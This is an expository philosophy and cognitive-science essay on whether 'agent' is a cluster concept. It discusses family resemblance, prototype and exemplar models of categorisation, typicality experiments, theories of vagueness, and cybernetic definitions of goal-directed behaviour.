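# Is "agent" a cluster concept? Family resemblance, prototypes and degrees of agency

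## What it means to say that "agent" has no definition

In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts, and most writers add that it acts toward goals. Philosophers apply the word to people who do things for reasons, economists to buyers and firms, biologists to organisms and sometimes to single cells, and computer scientists to programs and robots that sense their surroundings and respond to them. Almost everyone agrees that a person is an agent and a stone is not. Insects, bacteria, thermostats, chess programs and chatbots fall in between, and two people who agree on exactly how a thermostat works can still disagree about whether it is an agent. The word "goal" is similarly hard to define, since a river reliably reaches the sea but few people would say that it aims to.

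"Agent" may have a definition that nobody has found yet. Or it may have none, and things may count as agents because they resemble clear cases or have enough features from a list, no single one of which is required. Philosophers who hold this second view call "agent" a cluster concept. They borrow the idea from older arguments about games, knowledge and art, and psychologists have since developed exact models of how a concept without a definition could work.

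### Classical definitions

A classical definition is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor", which applies to something if and only if it is unmarried and a man. Each condition is necessary, since neither a married man nor an unmarried woman is a bachelor. Together they are sufficient, since anything that meets both is a bachelor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the conditions must also hold across all possible worlds, meaning in every situation that could arise. So even if every agent on Earth happened to contain carbon, "contains carbon" would not belong in the definition of "agent" unless a carbon-free agent were impossible. One imagined counterexample is therefore enough to refute a proposed definition.

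Classical definitions are attractive because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the same conditions explain how people learn a concept (by assembling its parts), how they sort things under it (by checking each part) and what the concept refers to. But attempts to find such definitions have a poor record. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most people deny that she knows the time. Magnus (2022), in *clusters without cluster concepts*, describes how philosophers usually respond, first by proposing that knowledge is justified true belief plus some further condition X, and then by no longer bothering to say what X is.

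Good definitions may just be hard to find. In *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, Longworth and Scarantino (2010) think that art has no classical definition, but they concede that repeated failure to find one supports this only inductively and does not make a definition logically impossible. The same caution applies to "agent".

### Games, families and clusters

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the alternative its best-known form in sections 65 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He tells his reader to look at board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses and check whether they all have anything in common, instead of assuming that they must. Many ball games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and patience has no opponent. He calls the overlapping similarities he finds family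 resemblances, because build, eye colour and gait recur among relatives without any one trait appearing in all of them. He adds that a thread gets its strength from overlapping fibres, none of which needs to run its whole length.

Family resemblance without a common feature is coherent. For example, if four things have the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD, any two of them share two features, but no feature belongs to all four.

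Wittgenstein also argues that one can draw a sharp line around "game" for a special purpose, but that ordinary speakers have never drawn or needed one. Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and denied that an area with vague boundaries was an area at all. Wittgenstein replies that telling someone to stand roughly here can be a perfectly good instruction.

Resemblance alone, however, cannot separate agents from other things, because even very different things are alike in some way. Longworth and Scarantino quote Noël Carroll's remark that an alien carburettor resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. Similarly, a stone resembles a human being in having mass. Anyone who classifies agents by resemblance therefore has to specify which similarities count.

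Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, did this for artworks in 2000. As Longworth and Scarantino set out his account, a concept is a cluster concept when there is a list of features that meets four conditions:

- A thing with all the features falls under the concept.
- Some smaller selections of the features are also sufficient, with some indeterminacy about which.
- No single feature is necessary.
- A thing with none of the features does not fall under the concept.

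Gaut lists ten criteria for art, including beauty, expressing emotion, intellectual challenge, skill and the intention to make art. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* arguably lacks beauty. Gaut thinks ancient Egyptian art was neither intellectually challenging nor intended as art, but that it still qualifies because it is beautiful, skilful and expressive and belongs to an established art form.

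Fokt (2014), in *The Cluster Account of Art*, stresses that Gaut rejects both a minimum count and a minimum total weight as the test for having "enough features". One has to inspect each combination and judge whether something with just those features would be art. Some combinations fail, since a philosophy paper can be original, complex and intellectually challenging without being an artwork. Two sufficient combinations may have no feature in common, so two artworks need share nothing on the list. (Gaut allows one exception to the rule against necessary features: every artwork is an artefact.) Fokt notes that the method is laborious, because ten features yield 1,024 combinations to inspect. A list of five for "agent" would yield 32. He also argues that the sufficient combinations change with context, because people demand more originality of a modern painting than of a medieval altarpiece.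 A cluster account of "agent" faces a similar worry, because biologists and economists use the word so differently.

Aaron Meskin pointed out a technical flaw in the four conditions. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the list for art, all four still hold, so an irrelevant feature would count toward being art. Longworth and Scarantino fix this by requiring each feature to belong to at least one sufficient group that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed. "Plans" belongs on a list for agency only if there is such a group for it. They then write the account as a string of alternatives, so that a thing falls under the concept if it has P, Q and R, or Q, R, S and T, and so on. Wittgenstein had foreseen someone claiming that such a string is what all the cases have in common, and he dismissed this as "only playing with words". Longworth and Scarantino call the string a definition,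 though a non-classical one.

### Prototypes and exemplars

Gaut relies on case-by-case judgement, but psychologists proposed a calculation. Their prototype model grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s. In the version Murphy (2002) describes in the chapter *Theories*, a prototype is a summary of the whole category. He warns against picturing it as one ideal member, since no single bird could represent both penguins and hummingbirds. The summary is a list of features, each with a weight. For weapons, "can do harm" has a high weight and "made of metal" a low one. To classify a new object, a person adds up the weights of the features it has, subtracts something for features foreign to the category, and compares the total with a threshold.

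Here is a version for "agent", with invented weights and without the deduction for foreign features.

| Feature | Weight | Human | Insect | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets round obstacles | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Senses and corrects | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Plans | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| Acts unprompted | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Maintains its own boundary | 0.1 | yes | yes | no |
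| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

With a threshold of 0.5, the insect is an agent and the thermostat is not, but with a threshold of 0.35 both are. Two people could therefore agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about the thermostat, only because they chose different thresholds. The weights matter too. If 0.2 of the weight moves from "gets round obstacles" to "senses and corrects", the thermostat rises to 0.6 while the insect stays at 0.8.

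Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, did without the summary altogether. In their exemplar model a person remembers individual cases and compares each new thing with them. The probability of putting a thing x in category A is its total similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to all remembered cases:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{\text{all } e} s(x,e)}$$

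Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and each mismatched feature multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, here one half for every feature. Suppose someone remembers a human and an insect as agents, and a stone and a pendulum, which have none of the five features, as non-agents. The thermostat differs from the human on three features (similarity 0.125) and from the insect, the stone and the pendulum on two each (similarity 0.25 each). Its probability of being called an agent is its total similarity to the two agents divided by its total similarity to all four examples, which is 0.375/0.875, or 0.43.

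If the same person also remembers a bacterium as an agent, with the same features as the insect, the probability rises to 0.625/1.125, or 0.56, even though the thermostat and the rule haven't changed. Remembered non-agents also affect the probability. Without the pendulum, the original 0.43 would have been 0.375/0.625, or 0.6.

When similarities are multiplied rather than added, a mismatch on one important feature, with a multiplier close to zero, can also make the overall similarity close to zero, however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which matches a human being in many respects, yet nobody is tempted to call it human. If the multiplier for "gets round obstacles" were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the thermostat's probability with the original four cases would fall from 0.43 to about 0.07. That feature would then behave almost like a necessary condition,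 though nobody had stipulated it as one.

Close matches also count for more than middling ones. A thing that differs from one remembered agent on one feature and from another on three has a summed similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. If it differed from both on two features, the sum would be only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. There can therefore be a stronger case for calling a new machine an agent if it closely resembles one odd agent than if it vaguely resembles several. Robert Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* presents a later form of the model that derives the multiplication from distances. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so adding the distances on separate features multiplies the similarities.

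### Shared features, weights and degrees

"Agent is a cluster concept" can mean that no feature is common to all agents, that some features count more than others toward being an agent, or that being an agent comes in degrees. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one need not support the others.

A concept can have no feature that all its instances must share, even if it doesn't weight features. Suppose an agent is anything that either plans and acts unprompted, or gets around obstacles and senses and corrects. Humans and insects qualify, thermostats do not, and the two alternatives share no feature. This rule need not be vague. Longworth and Scarantino note that a set of precise alternatives is itself precise, so they have to add indeterminacy separately.

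Weighting the features does not rule out one that all agents share. In the table, the four features other than "gets round obstacles" add up to 0.7, so if the threshold is 0.75, nothing can be an agent without getting round obstacles. If the threshold is above 0.9, every feature becomes necessary, and the prototype becomes a classical definition. Arguably, a weighted sum with a fixed threshold is a definition whatever the threshold.

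Weights don't make membership a matter of degree either. Typicality is how good an example of a category something is, while graded membership is the degree to which it belongs to the category. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) gives the example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are entirely birds. Earlier writers took such cases to show that typicality and membership rest on different mental processes. Hampton replies that a single scale of similarity can produce both. In his model, typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0, climbs through a borderline region and then levels off at 1. An insect could therefore be a poor example of an agent and still be fully an agent.

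A concept can also come in degrees without being a cluster concept. "Tall" depends on little besides height, yet it has many borderline cases. If agency depended on a single feature, such as the ability to plan, there would still be borderline agents as long as that ability came in degrees. Finding hard cases between stones and people is therefore weak evidence that "agent" has no defining feature.

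Even a true borderline case need not be a partial member of a category. A word is vague when no sharp line separates what it covers from what it does not, and theorists disagree about why. Some attribute this to our ignorance of where the line lies, while Longworth and Scarantino hold that the word's meaning leaves the matter unsettled. Neither view implies that a thermostat is 40 per cent of an agent. The 0.4 in the table is a sum of weights, and the 0.43 from the exemplar model is the chance that somebody will apply the word "agent".

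### The concept and the things it covers

That last number is about people's concept of agency, not about agents themselves. The Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts* describes the classical theory as holding that anyone who has an ordinary concept knows the necessary and sufficient conditions for falling under it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a view about the conditions things must meet to fall under a concept, regardless of who knows them. Someone could accept that there are such conditions but deny that everyone who has the concept knows them.

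Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Resemblance may guide their quick judgements, but they do not think it makes something a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly allows that a concept may have prototype structure even if that structure plays no part in determining what the concept refers to. Similarly, people might sort agents by weighted resemblance even though everything they sort correctly shares one mechanism that those people have never heard of.

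The reverse is also possible. A student might follow a simple rule, such as calling something an agent if her textbook does, even though the textbook's examples have no feature in common.

Longworth and Scarantino find the same ambiguity in Morris Weitz, who in 1956 proposed replacing definitions of art with "criteria of recognition". These could be the signs people use to recognize an artwork or the properties that make it one. Experiments and surveys on agency measure the signs people use to recognize agents. They show what makes something an agent only if being an agent is nothing more than meeting the standards by which competent speakers apply the word. The same assumption is easy to accept for "game", since nobody expects science to discover what games really are, but it is false for "dog". Much of the disagreement about agents is over whether "agent" is more like "game" or "dog".

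## Typicality, degrees and vagueness in experiments on concepts

Wittgenstein told his readers to look at games and see whether they had anything in common. In the 1970s psychologists began to do this systematically for ordinary categories. They asked students to describe things like chairs, fruits and vehicles and to say which were the best examples of their category. The results made prototype theory a serious account of concepts. These experiments didn't cover agents, but they help to interpret patterns in the answers people might give about agents.

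### Shared features and good examples

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. For each they chose 20 items, ranging from obvious examples to doubtful ones (from car to elevator in the case of vehicles). Each of 400 psychology students listed the attributes of six items, with ninety seconds per item. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the total weight of its attributes, so items that shared attributes with many other members scored highly.

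Other students had earlier rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The order of these ratings closely matched the order of the scores, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 would mean identical orders).

Four of the categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category.

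The best examples had much more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared 2. For clothing, the figures were 21 and 0. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why their audiences kept insisting that the members of a category must have many things in common, even when they could not name one that every member had. People hear the category's name, think of the best examples and notice how alike those are. "Agent" may produce the same illusion. Someone who thinks of a person, a dog and a crow will find that all three perceive, learn, move about and want things, and may expect "agent" to be easy to define.

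Rosch and Mervis's lists, however, include doubtful members, such as words and a screwdriver as weapons and a telephone as furniture. If a telephone isn't furniture, the fact that it shares no feature with chairs is not evidence about whether all furniture has something in common. Their conclusion that the members had no common feature therefore depends on their assumption about which things were members. A list of agents that included a thermostat would have the same problem, since people disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

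Typicality also varies in categories whose members have a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis showed students 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. All the cars shared many attributes, and so did all the chairs. Students still rated some cars as better examples than others, and their ratings followed the attributes that only some cars had. The correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Rosch and Mervis say that their principle applies whether or not a category has common features or formal criteria for membership. So by their own account, differences in typicality don't show that a category lacks common features.

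To test whether shared features cause typicality, Rosch and Mervis built artificial categories out of letters. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, each with its letters scrambled. No letter occurs in all six strings, and the first and last have no letter in common, while the middle two overlap most with the rest. Students learned to tell such a category from one with different letters. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end ones, and they ranked the middle strings as better examples. These differences disappeared in a control category where every string overlapped equally with the others. People can therefore learn a category that has no common feature, although the students could have memorised the six strings one by one.

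Typicality also depends on what people contrast a category with. The more attributes a pictured car shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the worse an example of a car it was (a correlation of −0.86). A machine that only follows instructions may look like a poor agent when people contrast agents with tools, but a better one when they contrast agents with inanimate objects, since it moves and reacts.

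Typicality can even change while the things themselves stay the same. Laura Novick reported in 2003 that people rated an airplane a more typical vehicle in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the ratings were back to normal about four and a half months after them. It would be odd to say that airplanes were vehicles to a greater degree while the ratings were higher.

### Remembered cases or a summary

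These results leave open what people store in memory. One argument that they store a prototype is based on experiments where people learn to sort dot patterns or faces that are distortions of an average pattern. They classify the average, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they studied. Several days later, their performance has declined more on the studied patterns than on the average.

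Medin and Schaffer reply that memory for individual cases could produce both results, because the average pattern closely resembles many remembered ones. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, they compared their exemplar model with models that add up the evidence from separate features, as the prototype model does. The models make different predictions about new items that closely match one remembered case but not the others. The exemplar model consistently fitted the data better. However, such experiments typically used about four items per category and categories that were hard to tell apart, which makes it easier and more useful to remember each item separately. The results may not carry over to a category like "agent", since people have met thousands of its members.

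Medin and Schaffer also assume that people store only the features they paid attention to. If two engineers see the same ten robots, but one attends to whether each robot plans and the other to whether it moves by itself, they will remember different things. They may later disagree about whether an eleventh robot is an agent, even if they agree on all the facts in front of them.

Prototype models, in which people compare things with a summary of a category, and exemplar models, in which they compare things with remembered cases, can both produce graded typicality. So if people rated a dog a better example of an agent than a bacterium, we couldn't tell from the ratings which comparison they were making. Even if we knew, we couldn't tell from that whether all agents have something in common.

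### Disagreement about what belongs

How typical something is of a category is a different question from whether it belongs to the category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to judge membership, yes or no, for 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked them again in another session. A separate group of 24 students rated the pairs for typicality. The first group agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. For pairs of middling typicality, such as bookends and furniture, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear boundary between members and non-members.

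The repeat session matters because a split vote has more than one explanation. Hampton imagines that 60 per cent of people say chess is a sport. Perhaps everyone is unsure and has a 60 per cent chance of saying yes, or perhaps 60 per cent firmly believe that it is a sport and 40 per cent firmly believe that it isn't. Neither explanation would imply that chess is 60 per cent of a sport. If everyone were equally unsure, people would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict one another, whereas if everyone had firm views, they would never contradict themselves. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students contradicted themselves, but less often than they contradicted one another, so both explanations were partly right.

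If 60 per cent of people in a survey called a thermostat an agent, and everyone held firmly to their answer, the split would suggest that people have different concepts of agency or set different thresholds. If people wavered, that would suggest that each person's own concept doesn't settle whether a thermostat is an agent. But people can waver even when a concept has an exact definition. Educated adults are more likely to agree that an equilateral triangle is a triangle than that a scalene one is, although both have three sides, which is all the definition requires.

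It also matters why people are unsure. In a 2004 study, Hampton let people call a borderline case "intermediate" and then asked them why. Their reasons divided evenly between not knowing enough, ambiguity in the words, and imprecision about whether the category was meant broadly or narrowly. They mostly gave ignorance as the reason for biological categories such as birds and fruit. The psychologist Barbara Malt likewise describes uncertainty about man-made things as a lack of clear boundaries. For example, more facts about a television would not help someone who wonders whether it is furniture or an appliance.

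This suggests a test for whether "agent" is more like "dog" or more like "game". We could take someone who is unsure whether a thermostat is an agent and tell her everything about how it works. If she then made up her mind, and other people with the same information agreed with her, her uncertainty would have been like uncertainty about whether a strange animal is a dog. If she still hesitated, it would be more like uncertainty about the television. The result would only be suggestive, because she might still lack a theory of which facts matter.

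### Better and worse odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, gave people the kind of rating task that Rosch had used for fruit and vehicles, but with concepts that have exact definitions, including "odd number", "even number" and "female". A whole number is odd if and only if it leaves a remainder when divided by 2, so no number is partly odd or a borderline case. People nevertheless rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, as they had with fruits. Adults also call 400 a better even number than 798.

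Differences in typicality don't show that a concept has no definition. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, yet "odd number" has a definition. Similarly, if people rated a human a better example of an agent than a worm, there might still be an exact definition of "agent" that both meet completely.

Differences in typicality also don't show that people think of membership as a matter of degree. People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, but when asked directly, they say that a number is either odd or not. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, make the general point that "prototype structure has no implication for whether subjects represent a category as being graded".

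Armstrong and colleagues' experiment shows that a concept with a definition, such as "odd number", can produce graded ratings. This is strong evidence against inferring from graded ratings that a concept lacks a definition, but much weaker evidence that other concepts have definitions. "Odd number" is a technical concept that mathematicians defined and schools teach, and most people can state the rule. Nobody has a comparable rule for "furniture", and the experiment gives no reason to think that "agent" has a definition.

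One reply distinguishes a concept's core, which determines what counts as an instance, from the signs people use to recognise instances. Grey hair may help someone pick out a grandmother in a crowd, but a woman is a grandmother because she is the mother of a parent. On this view, typicality ratings reflect the signs rather than the core.

Anyone can claim a hidden core for any concept, so the claim needs independent evidence. Odd numbers provide it, because people can state the core and will follow it even when it conflicts with appearances. They agree that 447 is odd even if they find it a poor example. A similar test for "agent" would use cases where appearances conflict with a proposed core. A hand puppet looks and moves like an agent, but almost everyone takes the puppeteer to be the agent. This suggests that people care about where the movement comes from as well as how it looks, but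 it doesn't show that any single condition decides every case.

The other reply is Hampton's threshold model, which derives both typicality and membership from a single scale of similarity. Hampton (1998) tested it on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories, plotting the share of people who judged an item a member against its average typicality rating. The points lay close to an S-shaped curve, as the model predicts. Hampton attributed the exceptions partly to unfamiliar items and partly to appearance, since looking like a member tended to raise an item's typicality.

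The model can accommodate odd numbers too, but only with unusual weights. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a remainder when divided by 2 has a weight of 0.8, being small has 0.1 and being familiar has 0.1, and that the threshold for membership is 0.75. Then 3 scores 1.0 and 447 scores 0.8, so both are members and 3 is more typical. The number 4 is small and familiar, but it scores only 0.2 and is not a member. The other two features together cannot reach 0.75, and the remainder alone exceeds it. Leaving a remainder is therefore necessary and sufficient for membership, so the model contains an exact definition.

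Graded ratings therefore cannot distinguish a concept with one decisive feature from a concept with several weaker ones. Researchers would have to remove one feature at a time and see whether people still applied the word. If people still called clear cases agents whichever single feature on a list was removed, that would be evidence that "agent" is a cluster concept.

Hampton accepts that any such threshold is technically a necessary and sufficient condition, but he adds that it differs slightly for each person on each occasion, whereas a defender of a classical definition wants a condition that stays the same across people and occasions.

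### How typicality, degree and vagueness come apart

People judge some odd numbers to be more typical than others, but being odd is neither a matter of degree nor vague. Degrees can also be exact. An employee who works two days out of five may count as 0.4 of a post on the payroll. Vagueness can remain even when people know all the relevant facts. We may know a man's height to the millimetre and still be unable to say whether he is tall.

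"Tall" is vague, but "taller than" is hardly vague, if at all. If two men differ in height, one is taller, even if both are borderline cases of "tall" or both are plainly short. Hampton makes the same point with a piano. Everyone agrees that the top two notes are high and that one is higher than the other. In the middle of the keyboard, people disagree about which notes count as high, but they can still put them in order.

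"Is an agent" and "more agent-like than" could be related in the same way. People might agree completely that a dog is more agent-like than a worm and a worm more than a thermostat, yet not know where to draw the line between agents and non-agents. An adult may also be better at pursuing goals than a toddler, although both are fully agents.

But heights and notes are easy to put in order because only one quantity matters. Hampton and two colleagues asked people to judge pairs of colours on the boundary between blue and purple. People called the bluer colour purple and the other blue in only 8 of nearly 6,000 trials. Categories like fruit have no such order. In an unpublished study, Hampton found that how people classified one borderline item had practically no bearing on how they classified another shown with it.

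Agency looks more like fruit in this respect. A bacterium keeps itself alive and acts without prompting, while a chess program searches millions of moves ahead but does nothing until someone starts a game. Which is more agent-like depends on how much planning counts relative to self-maintenance. We can safely rank one thing above another only when it has every agent-like feature the other has and more, as the insect does compared with the thermostat in the earlier table.

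### From a guided missile to a float valve

Here is a series of devices in which each does a little less than the one before:

1. A missile chooses one of several ships, predicts where it will be and steers round islands to reach it.
2. An operator chooses the ship, and the missile does everything else.
3. The missile still aims at where the ship will be, but it can't steer round islands.
4. The missile heads for wherever the ship is now.
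5. An autopilot has no target and holds a compass heading that the pilot sets.
6. A cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets.
7. A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature.
8. A float valve in a toilet cistern shuts off the water as the float rises.

Each step from the first device to the fourth removes one ability and adds none. Anyone who thinks that choosing targets, avoiding obstacles and predicting movement all count toward agency must therefore rank these four in the same order, however much weight they give each ability. After that the order is less secure. The autopilot steers and the cruise control does not, but it is unclear whether steering matters to agency, so someone could reasonably call the two equally agent-like.

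People will also draw the line between agents and non-agents in different places. Someone who thinks an agent must choose its own goals will draw it after the first missile, and someone who requires prediction will draw it after the third. Someone who thinks an agent must have one part that registers the difference between how things are and how they should be, and a separate part that acts, may draw it after the thermostat, because in the float valve the rising float simply pushes the valve shut. Each of these lines is fairly sharp, so the disagreement is about which features matter rather than about vagueness. It is the dispute between those who favour a definition and those who favour a cluster account.

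Vagueness appears when the steps are much smaller. Suppose that an agent is anything that looks far enough ahead, and that the third missile, which looks ten seconds ahead, qualifies. Now suppose we build a thousand more missiles, each looking a hundredth of a second less far ahead than the one before, so that the last does not look ahead at all. It is hard to believe that a hundredth of a second turns an agent into a non-agent. But if no single step does, then the last missile is an agent too. One can argue just as well in the other direction, that the third missile is not an agent because the last one isn't. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and Hampton sets out the same argument for men who differ in height by a tenth of a millimetre.

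Agency in this example depends on one feature that every agent has, but the paradox still arises because "far enough" is vague. A cluster theorist who cites thermostats and bacteria as hard cases therefore needs to show that they are hard because their features conflict, rather than because they have one feature to an intermediate degree.

Philosophers treat the borderline in three main ways:

- On the epistemic theory, which Timothy Williamson defends, one particular hundredth of a second does make the difference, but we don't know which.
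- On the supervaluation theory, which Kit Fine and Hans Kamp developed, it is neither true nor false that a middling missile is an agent, and a statement is true only if it would be true wherever one could reasonably draw the line.
- On degree theories, such as those that use Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic, the claim that the missile is an agent gradually becomes less true as the missile looks less far ahead.

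Each of these theories has a difficulty. Hampton's objection to the epistemic theory is that nothing in the way people use "tall" could set one exact height as its cutoff. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently, either one nation is systematically wrong or each has its own exact cutoff, and the same question then arises for every smaller group of speakers. Economists and biologists differ much more than that in how they use "agent".

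Fuzzy logic has trouble with contradictions. Zadeh gives a statement joined by "and" the truth value of its less true part. If it is 0.5 true that a missile is an agent, it is also 0.5 true that it isn't, so "it is an agent and it isn't" is half true. Supervaluation theorists count that statement as false, because it is false wherever one draws the line between agents and non-agents. They have to accept, however, that it is true that some missile in the series is the last agent, but not true of any particular missile that it is the last.

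Ordinary speakers may accept the contradiction. Hampton points out that "chess is both a sport and not a sport" can make sense. The speaker may mean that tournament chess is a sport and chess with one's children isn't, that chess is competitive but not physical, or that it counts as a sport only in a broad sense. "A thermostat is an agent and it isn't" could likewise be about different thermostats, different features, or a looser and a stricter use of the word. None of these readings requires a thermostat to be an agent to a degree.

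Supervaluation can produce degrees too. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed that the degree to which something belongs to a concept is the proportion of acceptable boundaries for the concept that would include it. Suppose one could reasonably require a missile to look anywhere from one to five seconds ahead to count as an agent. A missile that looks two seconds ahead meets a quarter of these requirements, so it is an agent to degree 0.25. This works because the missiles differ in one measurable respect, which fixes their order. Hampton objects that fruits have no such order unless one ranks them by similarity, which Kamp and Partee wanted to keep out of their account. To give bacteria and chess programs degrees of agency this way, one would first have to decide how much weight planning and self-maintenance should get.

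## Behavioural definitions of goal-directedness and their counterexamples

If we could define exactly which patterns of behaviour are goal-directed, we would have at least part of a definition of "agent". We could apply it to a missile, a thermostat or a worm by watching what it does, without first deciding whether it has a mind. Between the 1940s and the 1970s several scientists and philosophers tried to write such a definition. Critics replied with examples of things that fit the definitions but have no goals, and of things that have goals but do not fit. The dispute continues. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mistakes in action* that common sense counts biological systems as goal-directed, yet the concept "remains philosophically problematic".

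Many of these writers also wanted to avoid teleological terms, words such as "goal", "purpose" and "function" that describe a thing by what it is for. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who tried to replace "purpose" and "goal-direction" with other terms. They could not define a goal as whatever something wants or intends, because wanting and intending are themselves directed at ends.

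### Torpedoes, clocks and feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study objects only through their inputs and outputs. (Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer.) An output is any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour is any change of a thing relative to its surroundings. They ignored what the thing is made of and how its parts fit together, so that they could describe animals and machines in the same way. They then divided behaviour step by step:

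- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone or a bird soars on air currents.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. Otherwise it is purposeless, or random.
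- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for this.
- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where the goal will be. A cat does this when it chases a mouse, while an amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors were interested in negative feedback, in which the size of an error controls behaviour so as to reduce that error. Suppose a torpedo is 8 metres to the right of its proper course, and each correction moves it left by half the current error. The error shrinks from 8 metres to 4, then 2, then 1. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings from 8 metres right to 12 left, 18 right and 27 left, and it misses. They describe a machine that overshoots a moving light in this way and compare it with patients with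 a disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) denies that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to be purposeless. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands are not moving toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo, on the other hand, is purposeful in itself.

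They saw that the words "may be interpreted" might lead readers to find the distinction too vague to use. They replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. When we decide to drink, we choose the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. This reply doesn't help with the torpedo, which performs no voluntary acts, though it may be true of people. They also admitted that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept of purpose too useful to give up.

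Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, hoping to make the term more precise. But they defined the error that controls the behaviour as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone must decide which final state is the purpose before anyone can measure the error.

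The requirement that purposeful behaviour be active is also a problem. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives soaring as an example of passive behaviour, so, at least until it flapped its wings, a vulture circling on rising air to look for carrion would have no purpose.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacks nearly every step of the account given by Rosenblueth and his co-authors. He points out that a perfectly still object would "behave" if things moved around it, because its position relative to its surroundings would change. He also notes that they use the word "correlation" only once and never define it. He takes it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and this makes a goal very easy to find. For example, a firework supplies its own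 energy, and if it comes down beside a tree, it has reached a definite relation to the tree.

Tugby, in *Teleology*, describes another of Taylor's examples, a pendulum that a gust of wind disturbs and that returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings. Nobody thinks that the pendulum is trying to get there. Yet in mathematical terms it corrects its errors much as a heating system does. For small swings, the force that pulls the bob back is approximately

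$$F = -\frac{mg}{L}\,x$$

where m is the mass of the bob, g the strength of gravity, L the length of the string and x the distance from the lowest point. A simple heating controller might follow the rule

$$H = -K\,(T - T^*)$$

where H is the change in heating, T the temperature, T* the temperature somebody has set and K a constant. In both cases the correction is proportional to the error and has the opposite sign. Someone who looks only at inputs and outputs has little to tell them apart.

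Tugby thinks a pendulum is clearly not a negative feedback mechanism, because such mechanisms have something like a sensor whose readings adjust what the system does. That seems right, but it depends on the system's internal workings, which the 1943 approach deliberately left out. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could instead have said that the pendulum is passive, because its energy comes from the wind and gravity. This answer would work for the pendulum, but it would also exclude the vulture from the goal-directed systems.

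Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objects to almost everything in their original paper. According to Tugby, they hold that purposefulness is testable, since one can put a system in different situations and see whether it still heads for the same outcome. They also hold that purposefulness comes in degrees, and that a machine's goal may differ from the one its designer intended. For example, a weapon might pursue people nobody meant it to kill.

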